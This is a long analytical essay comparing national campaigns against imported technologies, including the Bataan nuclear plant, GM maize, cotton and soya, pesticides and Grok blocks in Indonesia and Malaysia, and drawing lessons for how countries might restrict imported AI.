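# Why some national campaigns against imported technologies succeeded, and what that implies for AI

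## What these campaigns are and how to tell whether one succeeded

Since the 1970s, citizens and officials in developing countries have tried to keep out technologies from foreign firms and institutions. Their targets have included a nuclear power plant, pesticides, genetically modified (GM) crops and, more recently, digital services, including AI chatbots. (Scientists alter the genes of GM crops in the laboratory, for example to make them resist insects or a weedkiller.) Some of these campaigns kept a technology out for decades, while others won a ban that the government soon dropped.

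The Philippines finished a nuclear plant at Bataan, across the bay from Manila, in 1984, at a cost of $2.3 billion according to the Inquirer's *Mothballed plant cost $2.3 billion*. In April 1986 a new president, Corazon Aquino, ordered officials to mothball it, keeping it idle but maintained so that it could in principle be started later. It has stood unused for 40 years, so the country managed to refuse a technology it had already built. In Mexico, a presidential decree of February 2023 banned GM maize from dough and tortillas immediately and required agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States challenged the decree under the two countries' trade agreement with Canada and won on all seven of its claims. By 6 February 2025, less than two years after the president issued the decree, Mexico had withdrawn the restrictions, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes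 Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* (2025).

A campaign here means an organised effort by citizens or officials to have a technology refused, stopped or restricted across a country. Sociologists usually use a narrower definition. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of research mostly on the United States, counts only groups that mobilise regular citizens for sustained political action. That definition would probably exclude Mexico's decree, which came from the president's office.

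An imported technology is one whose design, key parts or supply come mainly from firms or institutions abroad. The state usually cannot inspect the factory or summon the directors, so it has to act where the technology enters the country, and the supplier's home government may then object. A country's trade exposure is how much it stands to lose in exports, imports or tariff preferences if a trading partner objects.

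A lever is a means a campaign uses to get a decision: an election, evidence put to a regulator, a court, a donor or a trade relation. *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb's study of the American civil rights movement and of anti-nuclear movements, uses a similar list of five mechanisms (disruption, public preference, political access, the courts and international politics). Opponents can use the same levers, as the United States did with the trade agreement. A control point is a place where the state can physically or legally stop supply, such as a building site, a port, a licence or a network. A campaign needs both, since a signed order does little if officials have nowhere to enforce it. Bataan was a very good control point because it was a single building owned by the state. Seed is a very poor one because a farmer can save it, replant it and sell it to a neighbour.

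### Four tests of success

Whether a campaign succeeded depends on which of these questions one asks:

1. Did supply stop? The place to look is the control point: whether the operator started the reactor, the ship unloaded, the regulator issued the licence.
2. Did the decision last? The answer is a number of years, and preferably of changes of government too.
3. Did use really fall? This means looking in fields, kitchens and phones, and counting smuggled goods and workarounds.
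4. Who paid for it? Taxpayers, farmers, consumers and suppliers can all end up with part of the bill, and so can people who went without.

Each of these tests can allow for partial success. For the supply test, Kolb measured the success of anti-nuclear movements in 18 industrialised countries by the share of planned nuclear capacity that each country never built.

A campaign can pass the supply test and fail the others, mostly because the others need more people to cooperate. Stopping supply may take one signature. The decision lasts only if every later government leaves it in place, and use falls only if the people who wanted the technology give it up. Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into agenda setting, content, passage and implementation, and find that protest has the most influence on the agenda. A movement that is good at getting attention may be bad at checking whether customs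 officers still enforce the decision ten years later.

How long a decision lasts depends partly on its form. A moratorium is meant to last until some condition is met, whereas a permanent ban has no such condition. Mothballing also leaves room for reversal, because the plant still exists. The decision to mothball the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines has lasted forty years, but it could still be reversed. The state has preserved and maintained the plant, according to a country profile by the IAEA (2018), the UN's nuclear agency. The government is now considering whether to refurbish and start it, according to World Nuclear News' *The mothballed nuclear power plant* (2026). Lelis (2026), in *Government mulls Bataan nuclear plant privatization*, reports that the government is also weighing a sale after an encouraging feasibility study.

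Use is harder to measure than supply, as Mexico's maize imports show. In the 2023–24 season, with the decree in force, the United States shipped a record 24.5 million tons of maize to Mexico, according to DRG News (2025). The decree had not shrunk the trade as a whole, but that figure includes both GM and non-GM maize, so we can't tell from it whether tortilla makers changed what they bought. A fall in imports would not have proved that the decree worked either, because volumes also move with prices and harvests. The US Department of Agriculture expects new import records in 2026 and 2027, and El Economista's *México batirá récord de importaciones de maíz en 2026 y 2027* (2026) connects the forecast with Mexican farmers planting less because inputs cost more and maize sells for little.

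Philippine governments spent 64.7 billion pesos repaying the Bataan loan, 43.5 billion in principal and 21.2 billion in interest, according to Gulf News. *Philippines pays off nuclear power plant after 30 yrs* (2007), an AFP report in The Financial Express, gives the cost as 21.2 billion pesos "on a debt of 1.06 billion dollars", which looks like the interest alone. The government paid the last instalment in April 2007, 21 years after Aquino's order. The Philippines would have owed the loan even if the plant had run, so the repayments shouldn't be counted as the cost of refusal. That cost is the value of the electricity the plant would have produced, minus the expense and risk of running it, plus upkeep, which Gulf News puts at about $1 million a year.

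The four tests describe what happened to the technology but do not establish that the campaign caused it. As Amenta and colleagues point out, that requires showing that the result would not have come about without the movement. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay that compares earlier protests against technologies with protests against AI, tries to estimate this effect. It defines a protest's influence as the probability of the outcome with the protest minus the probability without it, and guesses 30–50 percentage points for Europe's de facto halt to new GM approvals in the late 1990s and 10–30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out. The definition is sound, though a reader had to correct the original version, which took the outcome as certain once people had protested. The numbers are best taken as informed guesses, since they are based on a few hours' reading per case by someone who discloses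 having joined AI protests.

Passing all four tests also doesn't make a refusal wise. The Bataan nuclear plant never started, so the supply test is easy to apply. Whether Filipinos are better off without it depends on how likely an accident was, what fuel they burned instead and what they paid for it, and people who agree on what happened still disagree about that. A campaign can also lose everywhere and have been right about the danger.

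### The cases

The table gives the year of the main refusal, or the years of the first and last if there were several. The lever listed is the one that did most to decide the outcome, whichever side used it.

| Country | Technology | Year | Deciding body | Main lever | Position in December 2026, or at the date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Bataan nuclear plant | 1986 | President | Election | Idle; sale or refurbishment under consideration |
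| Sri Lanka | Highly toxic pesticides | 1995–2011 | Pesticide regulator | Evidence of harm | Paraquat, a weedkiller, off the market by 2011 |
| Brazil | GM soya | 1998 | Federal court | Court | Legal since 2005 |
| India | GM cotton | 2001 | Biotechnology regulator | Evidence put to a regulator | Legal since 2002 |
| Zambia | GM maize as food aid | 2002 | Government | Donors | Government confirmed refusal, October 2002 |
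| Kenya | GM crops and food | 2012 | Cabinet, later the courts | Court | Appeal court put the end of the ban on hold, March 2025 |
| India | Free Basics (free access to selected websites) | 2016 | Telecoms regulator | Evidence put to a regulator | Facebook withdrew the service, February 2016 |
| Thailand | Paraquat, chlorpyrifos and glyphosate | 2019 | Hazardous substances committee | Trade | Ban on the first two from June 2020; limits on glyphosate |
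| India | GM mustard | 2022 | Supreme Court | Court | Judges split, July 2024 |
| Mexico | GM maize in food and feed | 2023 | President, then trade panel | Trade | Restrictions gone since February 2025; planting ban since March 2025 |
| Kenya | Worldcoin (paid people for iris scans) | 2023 | Interior ministry, then High Court | Court | Court ordered deletion of the data, May 2025 |
| Philippines | GM rice and aubergine | 2024 | Court of Appeals | Court | Court revoked the permits, April 2024 |
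| Indonesia and Malaysia | Grok (AI chatbot) | 2026 | Communications authorities | Evidence of harm | Both had lifted their blocks by February 2026 |

### Four ways AI reaches a country

Only the last row concerns an AI system, and it covers just one of the forms AI takes. Grok is a hosted AI service. It runs on its supplier's computers and people use it over the internet, so the state's main control point is the network. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run on suitable hardware, so after the first download there may be no supplier left to stop. A data centre is a building that needs land, power and permits, which makes it the closest AI equivalent to Bataan, but refusing one does not keep out services that run on computers elsewhere. AI also comes built into products such as phones, medical scanners or a tax office's software, not always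 with the buyer's knowledge, and the control points there are product approval and public purchasing.

### What a comparison of cases can and cannot support

The table's thirteen cases are a small sample and were not chosen at random. Kolb describes the same problem in research on nuclear power. Comparative studies kept returning to France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, where protest was strong, and mostly neglected Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, where movements stopped nuclear power before anyone had built a plant. The cases in the table are well known because they had visible results, such as an empty reactor or a trade ruling. Campaigns that quietly persuaded a ministry never to invite bids, or that fizzled out after two meetings, leave little visible evidence. *Efficacy of AI Activism* also discusses hindsight bias. Once a state has rejected a technology, people tend to conclude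 that it was never viable. The table can therefore show how a lever worked where it worked, but not how likely it is to work.

Several possible causes also tend to be present at once. Aquino gave the order on Bataan about two months after an uprising toppled the dictator who commissioned the plant, four days after the Chernobyl accident, and amid allegations of corruption in the contract. Any of these might have been enough, and we can't tell which from one case. This seems to be typical. Amenta and colleagues found 50 positive links between movements and political results in the studies they reviewed, and in 47 the size of the effect varied with something else, most often with which parties held power.

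Most of that research also comes from rich democracies. Kolb deliberately limits the theory to them because of the problems of applying western theory to protest in the South. Earlier work on AI has a similar focus. *Go Mobilize* uses Europe's GM protests of the late 1990s to ask whether protest could bring about a pause in AI development led by the United States. A country that imports its AI usually has no leading developer to pause, so it can only decide what to let in.

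Comparisons within one case help with some of this. They use John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which Pavone's *Selecting Cases for Comparative Sequential Analysis* describes as choosing cases that had different outcomes but are very similar in other relevant ways. Two countries are rarely that similar, but two products in one country in the same year come much closer because they share a government, press, courts and trading partners. Thailand set out to ban three pesticides in 2019 but ended up banning only two. The third, glyphosate, must have escaped because of something about the product or about who was defending it.

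Mexico offers a similar comparison, with one crop and two uses. About six weeks after the government withdrew its restrictions on GM maize in food and feed, President Claudia Sheinbaum issued a constitutional ban on growing it, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Mexico Bans the Cultivation of Genetically Modified Corn*. Trade exposure is the obvious explanation, because the food and feed rules put $5.6 billion a year of American maize exports at risk, and a planting rule threatened much less. But the measures also differed in age and rationale. Mexico had already prohibited commercial planting for years, according to Grainews' *Mexico formally repeals restrictions on GM corn after trade panel ruling* (2025), so no farmer had to give up a legal crop, and the argument for that prohibition was about contamination of native maize. The comparison rules out explanations based on Mexico's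 politics in general, but it can't separate the effects of trade exposure, the age of the rule and the strength of the argument.

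## Whether the technology can be kept out at all: smuggled seeds in India and Brazil

Mexico's ban on planting GM maize works only if officials can find the plants or the people selling the seed. In 2001 it was illegal to grow GM cotton in India and GM soya in Brazil, and both countries had agencies to enforce the bans. Farmers planted the crops anyway, and both governments eventually legalised them. So before a campaign chooses its methods, it should look for a point at which the technology can be controlled.

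A reactor is about the easiest technology to keep out, as Bataan showed. It has a single site and one supplier, its fuel comes in a few large deliveries, and everyone on the grid knows whether it is running. A pesticide is harder to keep out because thousands of shops can sell it. But imports pass through ports, dealers need licences, and farmers use up what they buy, so they must return to a seller every season. Some will buy from illegal sellers. Indian growers of unapproved cotton buy the weedkiller glyphosate in 20-litre drums from underground networks, according to *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026).

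Seed is harder still to keep out, because it fits in a pocket and multiplies quickly. *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India* (Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha, 2011) reports that a grower producing cotton seed plants an acre with 240 grams of one parent line and 600 grams of the other, and harvests 100 to 300 kilograms of seed. That fills about 220 to 670 of the packets that farmers buy.

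### India: cotton that nobody had approved

Bt cotton carries a gene from a soil bacterium that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms, the caterpillars that eat cotton bolls. Mahyco, an Indian seed company and Monsanto's partner, had spent five years developing it under the official procedure. When Mahyco applied for clearance in June 2001, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee told it to repeat its field trials, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001). That season bollworms ravaged the cotton in the western state of Gujarat, but some fields were unharmed. Mahyco became suspicious and reported them, according to Down To Earth's *Genetic crime*.

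The healthy plants were Navbharat 151, which a company in Ahmedabad had registered as an ordinary hybrid. The environment ministry bought a packet, and a laboratory at Delhi University found the Bt gene in it. Two inspectors visited the fields on 8 October. On 18 October the committee ordered Gujarat to uproot and burn the crop, destroy the harvested cotton and seed, and work out compensation for the farmers. State officials replied that the crop covered nearly 11,000 acres and that farmers had already picked it twice. On 31 October the committee backed down and told Gujarat to buy the cotton at the official support price, destroy the seed, store the lint and burn only what remained after picking.

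Gujarat resisted the milder order too. Its agriculture minister called the task "highly impractical and unnecessary", according to Down To Earth's *Follow Up* (2001). Narendra Modi, who had just become the state's chief minister, later boasted that he had told the ministry it would have to arrest him first, according to GMWatch's *Gujarat's chief minister "BT" crazy* (2004). GMWatch campaigns against GM crops, and the story makes Modi look good, but it fits what Gujarat did.

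It isn't clear how many farmers meant to grow a GM crop. One grower in Bunsha's *A can of boll worms* said that a shopkeeper had recommended the seed and described learning about its genes from television. Others knew or guessed that the seed was modified. Cotton Grower's *10 Years of Bt in India* reports that in May 2001, months before the scandal, 25 to 30 Gujarati farmers travelled 800 miles to a cotton institute to check whether their seed had the gene, and were delighted to learn that it did. Demand seems to have grown mainly because of what people saw in the fields that autumn.

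India approved three of Mahyco's Bt hybrids on 26 March 2002, the day after a farmers' organisation held a rally and threatened civil disobedience. In *Whose Numbers Count?*, Ronald Herring (2007) calls the approval largely a fait accompli, since Gujarat and Maharashtra had already agreed to the farmers' demands. But Mahyco's trials were well advanced by then, so the illegal crop may have affected when India approved the hybrids more than whether it did.

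The approval did not cover Navbharat's seed, which kept spreading. Ramaswami and colleagues estimated the unapproved area from trade and press accounts and took the approved area from an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology:

| Year | Approved Bt cotton (million hectares) | Unapproved Bt cotton (million hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2003 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
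| 2005 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2006 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

Price probably explains much of the shift to legal seed after 2005. That year Herring found official packets selling for 1,450 to 1,800 rupees in Gujarat and locally made illegal ones for 300 to 500. In 2006 the state of Andhra Pradesh imposed price controls that halved the official price, and other states followed. Regulators were also approving many more hybrids. Cheaper legal seed took market share from the illegal trade, which raids had failed to do. In Gujarat, though, a survey of 200 growers still found illegal seed on 60% of their cotton area in 2007.

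### Brazil: soya from across the border

In Brazil, the smuggling began before the ban. Federal police seized sacks of GM soya seed from Argentina in February 1998, according to *The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil* (Bauer, 2006). That September, a federal court agreed with Greenpeace and the consumer institute IDEC that GM crops needed an environmental impact assessment before sale. Days later, the national biosafety commission approved Monsanto's glyphosate-resistant soya, but the court's ruling kept the approval from taking effect. In June 1999, another ruling banned planting and sale until the government set safety and labelling rules, and Monsanto lost its appeal the next month, according to a timeline by Borges (2004).

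Bauer says Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, has an uncontrollable 500-kilometre border with Argentina. Growers there said the new soya cut their herbicide costs by 20%. One joked, in an article that the American farm-policy institute IATP carried, "Bags of it just fall from trucks and people plant it."

Rio Grande do Sul's governor, from the left-wing Workers' Party, took office in 1999 and tried to make the state a GM-free zone. Over one season officials ran 700 tests on grain silos, confiscated 3,588 sacks and referred 24 producers to the police. The sacks held about 215 tonnes, while the state's soya harvest a few years later was 9.6 million tons. The large farmers' federation, FARSUL, organised roadblocks. In November 1999 the state government offered a three-week pause in which farmers could replant with conventional seed at the state bank's expense, and FARSUL walked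 out. On 8 December the state parliament stopped enforcement, on the grounds that GM crops were a federal matter. The governor's side regained its enforcement power in court in November 2000 and lost the election two years later.

Nobody knows exactly how much GM soya farmers were growing, because there were no official statistics on the illegal crop. Bauer quotes estimates of 15% of the state's soya in 1999, 30% in 2000 and 80% by 2004, but the state's test kits found only 4% in November 1999. The seed producers' association gave IPS, a news agency, a figure of 70% for 2002. Its members were losing sales to smuggled seed, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but they also knew how far their sales had fallen.

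A Chinese import rule forced Brazil's national government to decide what to do about its GM soya. *Managing the Agricultural Biotechnology Revolution* (Yagci, 2016) explains that from early 2002 China required importers to certify whether their food was GM. President Lula took office in January 2003 for the Workers' Party, which had promised to block GM crops, and had to choose between burning the southern harvest and acknowledging that it contained GM soya. A decree of 26 March 2003 let farmers sell that year's crop until 31 January 2004 but kept the ban on planting, IPS reported. Farmers wanted to plant again, so in September the vice-president, visibly uneasy, signed a second decree allowing another season. Congress passed a permanent law in March 2005. Brazil could have stopped the harvest at its ports, but by 2003 that would have meant destroying an officially estimated 6 million tons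 of soya out of 51 million, according to GMWatch's *Brazilian state impounds cargos of transgenic soy*.

### Herring's case that farmers defeated everyone

Herring (2007), in *Stealth seeds*, treats the spread of unauthorised GM seed in India and Brazil as one phenomenon. Farmers in both countries saved, crossed, repackaged and traded the seed beyond the control of safety regulators and the companies that owned the technology. In an essay for CASI, a University of Pennsylvania centre for the study of India, Herring argues that Indian campaigners lost because they had not listened to farmers. The campaigners had warned since 1998 that sterile "terminator" seeds would tie growers to Monsanto. The seeds were in fact so fertile that neither Monsanto nor the government could contain them.

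Campaigners and companies, though opponents, both needed the state to stop unapproved planting. Monsanto had no Indian patent on the Bt gene. The safety law protected its product instead, because only approved hybrids were legal, and Monsanto's own partner reported the illegal fields.

There is good evidence that growers wanted the seed. Ramaswami and colleagues surveyed 160 cotton growers in Gujarat in 2004 and estimated that they would pay an average of 778 rupees for a packet of legal Bt seed and 3,050 rupees for illegal seed. The estimate for illegal seed was 1,975 rupees when they used only each grower's first answer, which reduces the risk that the prices in the questions influenced the replies. But the companies' defeat was less complete than the campaigners'. Yagci cites a 2005 farm study in which technology fees and slightly lower yields used up most of what Brazilian growers saved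 on inputs, so Monsanto was evidently collecting money on a crop that smugglers had brought into the country.

### The case that governments chose not to enforce

Ramaswami and colleagues used the same survey to argue against Herring. Navbharat 151 is a hybrid, a cross between two parent lines. Seed saved from a hybrid crop gives weaker plants with less resistance to pests, so a grower who wants a full yield needs fresh seed each year. To make it, workers remove the male parts of every flower bud by hand and pollinate the flower from the other parent, which takes about ten times the labour of ordinary cotton growing. In Gujarat a loose network of seed companies, growers and agents did this work, and many of them had once produced seed under contract for Navbharat. Officials could have raided that network without entering an ordinary farmer's field.

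State governments had the legal power to act. They can inspect and seize seed, except when one farmer passes it to another, and sellers exploited this exception by selling loose packets without a bill. Ramaswami and colleagues conclude that the states looked away because enforcement would have been unpopular. The central government wrote the rules, but the states would have had to enforce them against growers. Gujarat also had nearly half of the country's land for producing hybrid cotton seed, so enforcement there would have hurt a local industry. *Agricultural biotechnology in India (2005)* similarly describes how policy "chickens out" when a violation is good for business.

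Events in Andhra Pradesh partly support this argument. In October 2001 the committee ordered the state to stop production of the same seed in two districts. Herring reports that the authorities shut it down, and illegal cotton remained less common there than in Gujarat. The central government also barred Navbharat from the cotton seed business and prosecuted it. That looks like the right place to intervene, but the seed still spread because too many people already had the parent lines. Raids on breeders might have worked in 2000, but few people knew then that there was illegal seed to look for.

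The argument is also weaker for soya. Farmers can replant soya for years without losing the trait, so officials have no annual seed production to interrupt. Ramaswami and colleagues themselves note this difference between Brazil and India.

### Places where unapproved planting stayed small

Most of Brazil did not follow Rio Grande do Sul. Paraná and Mato Grosso, the main soya states further north, remained largely GM-free until legalisation. Their centre-right governments campaigned on the higher price of conventional soya, for which Bauer reports premiums of 4–10% from European buyers and 40% from Japan. Paraná also tested cargoes, and in May 2005 its port of Paranaguá turned back 745 truckloads that tested positive, equal to about 7% of those shipped, according to GMWatch's *Brazil* (2005), which reposted a trade report. The port was defying a Supreme Court ruling that it had to ship GM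 soya.

Enforcement and premiums don't fully explain why the ban held better outside Rio Grande do Sul, which had a longer border with Argentina and a climate better suited to the smuggled seed than that of the tropical states. Yet most Brazilian soya was GM within a few years of the 2005 law, which suggests that the court's halt had been limiting adoption. By the first test of success, the ban failed in Rio Grande do Sul and held fairly well in the other states for about six years.

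In Turkey, a 2010 law banned growing GM crops, and the state pays farmers more support if they can document that they planted certified seed. For cotton, the difference is 20% of the premium the state pays growers, according to Yagci. A grower who planted smuggled seed would lose that money every year. Domestic seed firms also had reason to want foreign GM seed kept out, and farmers' organisations were too weak to insist on having it. These are reasons to expect little smuggling, but confirming it would require testing plants in the fields.

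Maharashtra, Gujarat's neighbour, once looked like the best Indian example of containing illegal seed, but later events have weakened that example considerably. Ramaswami and colleagues had observed that illegal Bt cotton had not spread widely there, and pointed out that the state produced no hybrid seed and was home to Monsanto's joint venture.

### India's second wave

The newer unapproved cotton also tolerates herbicide, so farmers can spray glyphosate over the growing crop. The central government has known about it since 2018, when it set up an inspection committee whose report it never published, according to *India fails to weed out illegal herbicide tolerant cotton*. By 2021 farmers were planting it openly on 25–35% of Maharashtra's cotton area. The headline of a 2021 Genetic Literacy Project article, *'Let the government arrest us'*, reflects their defiance.

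A study released in October 2026 puts the figure at 58% for Maharashtra and 66% for Telangana. It estimates that HTBt cotton covered 6.5 to 7.2 million acres across India in the 2025–26 season, or 24–30% of all cotton, according to Business Standard's *Govt should allow HTBt cotton cultivation; farmers need tech* (2026). That is more land than illegal Bt cotton covered at its peak in 2005. The national total is rough because the study projects it from 16 districts in four states, and two seed-industry associations that want the government to approve the crop supported the study. The gene tests are stronger evidence. Nearly 42% of samples carried four added genes, including one that India has never approved in any crop.

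Farmers want herbicide-tolerant cotton because it saves them money on weeding. Weeding an acre by hand costs 12,000 to 15,000 rupees, while spraying it costs 750 to 850. Legal seed cannot undercut the illegal trade this time, because no legal version exists. Mahyco applied for approval in 2024, and the government has not decided. Farmers in Maharashtra could buy approved Bt seed from 2002, which may be why the state held out against the first illegal cotton but not the second. In Rajasthan, where herbicide-tolerant cotton is still rare, Jha reports rising demand for a different illegal seed that resists another pest.

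Officials have been firmer when the crop was small enough to manage. In 2019 they found and destroyed a plot of unapproved insect-resistant aubergine in the northern state of Haryana. The crop has been under a national moratorium since 2010. A panel of ministers has been reviewing the future of GM food crops since February 2026, but the government remains undecided, according to *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026).

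### Four questions to ask of any technology

| Question | Reactor | Pesticide | Hybrid cotton seed | Soya seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many control points are there? | One site | Ports, factories, dealers | Seed plots and dealers | The border, then silos and export ports |
| Who wants it? | Utility and government | Farmers and dealers | Farmers and local seed firms | Farmers, unless buyers pay more for non-GM |
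| Does it copy itself? | No | No | Yes, but the copies are weaker | Yes |
| Can officials see it in use? | Yes | Partly | Only with a test | Only with a test |

Demand for a technology has to be measured among the people who would use it. For GM seeds those people were farmers, so campaigners needed their support as well as that of consumers, which they already had. In a 1999 poll in Rio Grande do Sul, 72% of respondents said they would not buy GM food, but only 35% thought the state should prosecute farmers who planted GM crops.

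Cutting off a supplier works only until users can make their own copies. Farmers have to buy pesticide every season, so officials can keep controlling it through dealers. But farmers can save soya seed from their first harvest, and after that stopping the smuggler no longer helps. Similarly, an open-weight AI model can be copied once someone has downloaded it. Whether officials learn of the problem in time depends on how visible the technology is. *Local and global elites join hands* (Shah, 2005) reports that thousands of farmers had grown Navbharat's cotton for at least three years before the approval of 2002. The regulator found out only when bollworms ate the surrounding fields but not Navbharat's cotton.

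## Winning an election: the Bataan nuclear plant

Bataan posed none of the problems that smuggled seed did, because the government could decide whether the plant operated. For a decade that decision was Ferdinand Marcos's, and he wanted the plant. Opponents enlisted experts, went to an American court and held a general strike, but the government didn't reject the plant until about two months after Marcos fell.

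### How Marcos chose Westinghouse

In the early 1970s the Philippines imported 95% of its energy, and the Arab oil embargo cut its petroleum imports by a quarter. Cesar Virata, Marcos's finance minister and later also prime minister, gave those figures in the Los Angeles Times' *$2.1 Billion Nuclear Plant, Never Used*, and said the IAEA and the World Bank had both thought nuclear power feasible for the country. In 1973 Marcos told the state utility, National Power, to negotiate for two reactors of about 600 megawatts each.

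The American company General Electric was well ahead of its rival Westinghouse by early 1974. *The $2.2 Billion Nuclear Fiasco*, Fortune's 1986 investigation, describes how Westinghouse overtook it in a deal that Marcos's executive secretary, Alejandro Melchor, called "cooked". Westinghouse hired Herminio Disini, a businessman who played golf with Marcos and whose wife was a cousin of Imelda Marcos. On 7 May 1974 Disini got the company's salesmen into the presidential palace to make their case to Marcos and the cabinet. Marcos chose Westinghouse in a written order on 7 June. A week later General Electric's team, not knowing that it had lost, presented a 200-page prospectus to National Power's nuclear committee, and the utility's board ratified Marcos's order the same day.

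Virata said that the government picked Westinghouse because it had the most experience, and denied that officials had signed with General Electric and then switched. That denial doesn't contradict Fortune's account, in which officials never signed with General Electric.

The price rose at every stage:

| Date | What Westinghouse was to supply | Price |
|---|---|---|
| May 1974 | Two 620-megawatt reactors | $500 million base price; about $650 million with fuel, transmission lines and other items |
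| September 1974 | Two reactors | $695 million base price |
| February 1976 | One 626-megawatt reactor | $722 million; $1.1 billion with interest and cost escalation |
| By January 1981 | The same reactor with design changes | $1.8 billion |
| 1986 | The finished plant | $2.2 billion |

Westinghouse's opening offer was lower than General Electric's, which Nuclear Engineering International puts at $700 million. But a palace team that kept comparing offers during 1974 found that almost every alternative, including General Electric, had become cheaper. National Power's general manager could not act on this because Marcos had ordered him to deal only with Westinghouse. The Philippines dropped the second reactor when it couldn't get financing for it. By then the country was paying more than twice as much per megawatt, excluding interest, as Westinghouse had first quoted.

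How much Disini earned is still disputed. Westinghouse says it paid him $17 million, about 1.5% of the contract. Jesus Vergara, who ran Westinghouse's Philippine distributor and had recruited Disini, told government investigators in 1986 that the commission was at least $50 million and that about $30 million of it went to Marcos. Vergara changed part of his account, first saying that he took a share himself and then denying it to Fortune. But in 2012 the Philippine anti-corruption court reached a similar total, finding that Disini had received $50.6 million from Westinghouse and the engineering firm Burns and Roe, and ordered him to hand it over, according to VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation.

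### The volcano and the regulator

National Power first chose a site on the Bataan shore. Ebasco, the American engineering firm it had hired to check sites, thought this one was too exposed to tsunamis, and they settled on a bluff eight miles farther north. The bluff is five miles from Mount Natib, a dormant volcano, and within 25 miles of three geological faults. Westinghouse began clearing the site in March 1976, before the Philippine Atomic Energy Commission had issued a construction permit and while Ebasco was still testing the ground. Two former Ebasco engineers told Fortune that the bulldozers had disturbed the seismic tests.

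The commission's only member at the time was a nuclear engineer called Librado Ibe. He doubted Ebasco's conclusions and asked the IAEA for help, and five of its experts visited in the spring of 1978. In their draft report, they said that Ebasco had dealt improperly with the earthquakes and the volcano, and recommended that construction stop until Ebasco had done more tests. Ebasco's project manager and three Philippine officials wrote in a memo that the consequences would be "disastrous" if the findings got out.

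The argument was mostly about which side of Mount Natib might erupt. Ebasco estimated that the volcano had been quiet for 70,000 years and said any eruption would be on the east flank, away from the plant. The IAEA team thought a west-flank eruption was possible. If so, the site might have been unusable. Engineers can strengthen a reactor against an earthquake, but an Ebasco manager wrote that nothing would make this one safe from a west-flank eruption, even with enough warning to remove the fuel. Ebasco said he was writing outside his expertise. The Philippine volcanology institute has since used charcoal deposits to date the last eruption to about 27,000 years ago. According to VERA Files, the institute classes Natib as "potentially active" but considers an eruption unlikely.

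The evidence had reached the right official, who was qualified to judge it and took it seriously, but it made little difference. Ibe says that the energy minister, National Power and Westinghouse's executives in Manila all urged him to approve the site, and that Westinghouse reminded him of the president's interest. He signed the permit in April 1979, a week after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, and left the country with his family four days later. He explained that it was unsafe to resist Marcos's lieutenants for too long.

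A few months later Marcos himself stopped construction and appointed a commission of inquiry under Ricardo Puno. Opponents of the plant thought he wanted to calm the protests; others believed that Three Mile Island had worried him. In November 1979, to general surprise, the commission found that the plant had "inadequate safeguards" and could endanger the public. It wanted the design brought up to American standards, including any new rules that resulted from Three Mile Island.

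Westinghouse and National Power renegotiated the contract, the price rose from $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion, and work resumed in January 1981. Only $55 million of the increase paid for safety equipment, and the rest was interest and inflation. The inquiry had led to a better-equipped reactor and a delay of a year and a half, which cost far more than the equipment.

### Suing in the supplier's country

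Westinghouse also needed an export licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which gave opponents a second government to try to influence. Westinghouse applied in November 1976. In January 1978 the State Department asked the NRC to wait, partly because the site was in an earthquake zone and close to two American bases with 32,000 service members. The department's doubts had faded by November, when the US government recommended licensing the reactor's components. Meanwhile, Westinghouse had kept building with materials that needed no licence.

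The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the licence on 6 May 1980. In its *Memorandum and Order* (1980), the majority said it would consider only dangers to American territory or the "global commons", such as the oceans. It held that it had no jurisdiction over harm to people in the Philippines, because American statutes apply only at home unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. It added that a fuller review would mean inspecting a site in the Philippines, which might intrude on the country's sovereignty. The majority thought the law allowed but did not require it to consider the risk to Americans on the bases, and it left that to the State Department and other agencies. Having excluded everyone who lived near the reactor, it concluded that even a meltdown would have an "insignificant" impact.

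The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, went to court with four other organisations, one of them Philippine. They had two main arguments. The Atomic Energy Act required the NRC to find that an export would not be "inimical" to American security or to public health and safety, and they argued that this finding meant nothing if nobody had reviewed the site or the design. They also argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, covered effects abroad.

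The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments on 30 March 1981. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Wilkey and Robinson, 1981), Judge Malcolm Wilkey relied heavily on the purpose of American export policy. Congress wanted the United States to be a dependable supplier, believing that buyers would otherwise turn to less careful ones and Washington would lose influence over the spread of nuclear weapons. Wilkey was careful not to endorse the plant, which would stand "in the shadow of four volcanoes in a known earthquake zone" (opinion quoted in Multinational Monitor's *Philippines*, 1981).

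A win in court might not have stopped the reactor either. Even Peter Bradford, the commissioner who most wanted the NRC to look at safety in the Philippines, thought that such a review could justify refusing an export only in "the most extraordinary case". The Philippine government had asked the court to uphold the licence. A campaign that sues in the supplier's country depends on duties that country's legislature chose to create, and it is in a weak position if its own government supports the sale in court.

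### From Morong to the people's strike

Opposition began in Morong, the town where the plant stands. When residents tried to find out what the project was in 1976, the military threatened them, according to the Inquirer's *How battle vs Bataan nuke plant was won* (2021), which is based on a book by veterans of the campaign. A Methodist minister and Sister Aida Velasquez, a Benedictine nun and chemist, put the residents in touch with technical specialists and with Filipino groups in the United States. These contacts were useful even though the American lawsuit failed. Robert Pollard, a nuclear engineer with the US-based Union of Concerned Scientists, gave the Puno inquiry an affidavit calling the plant unsafe.

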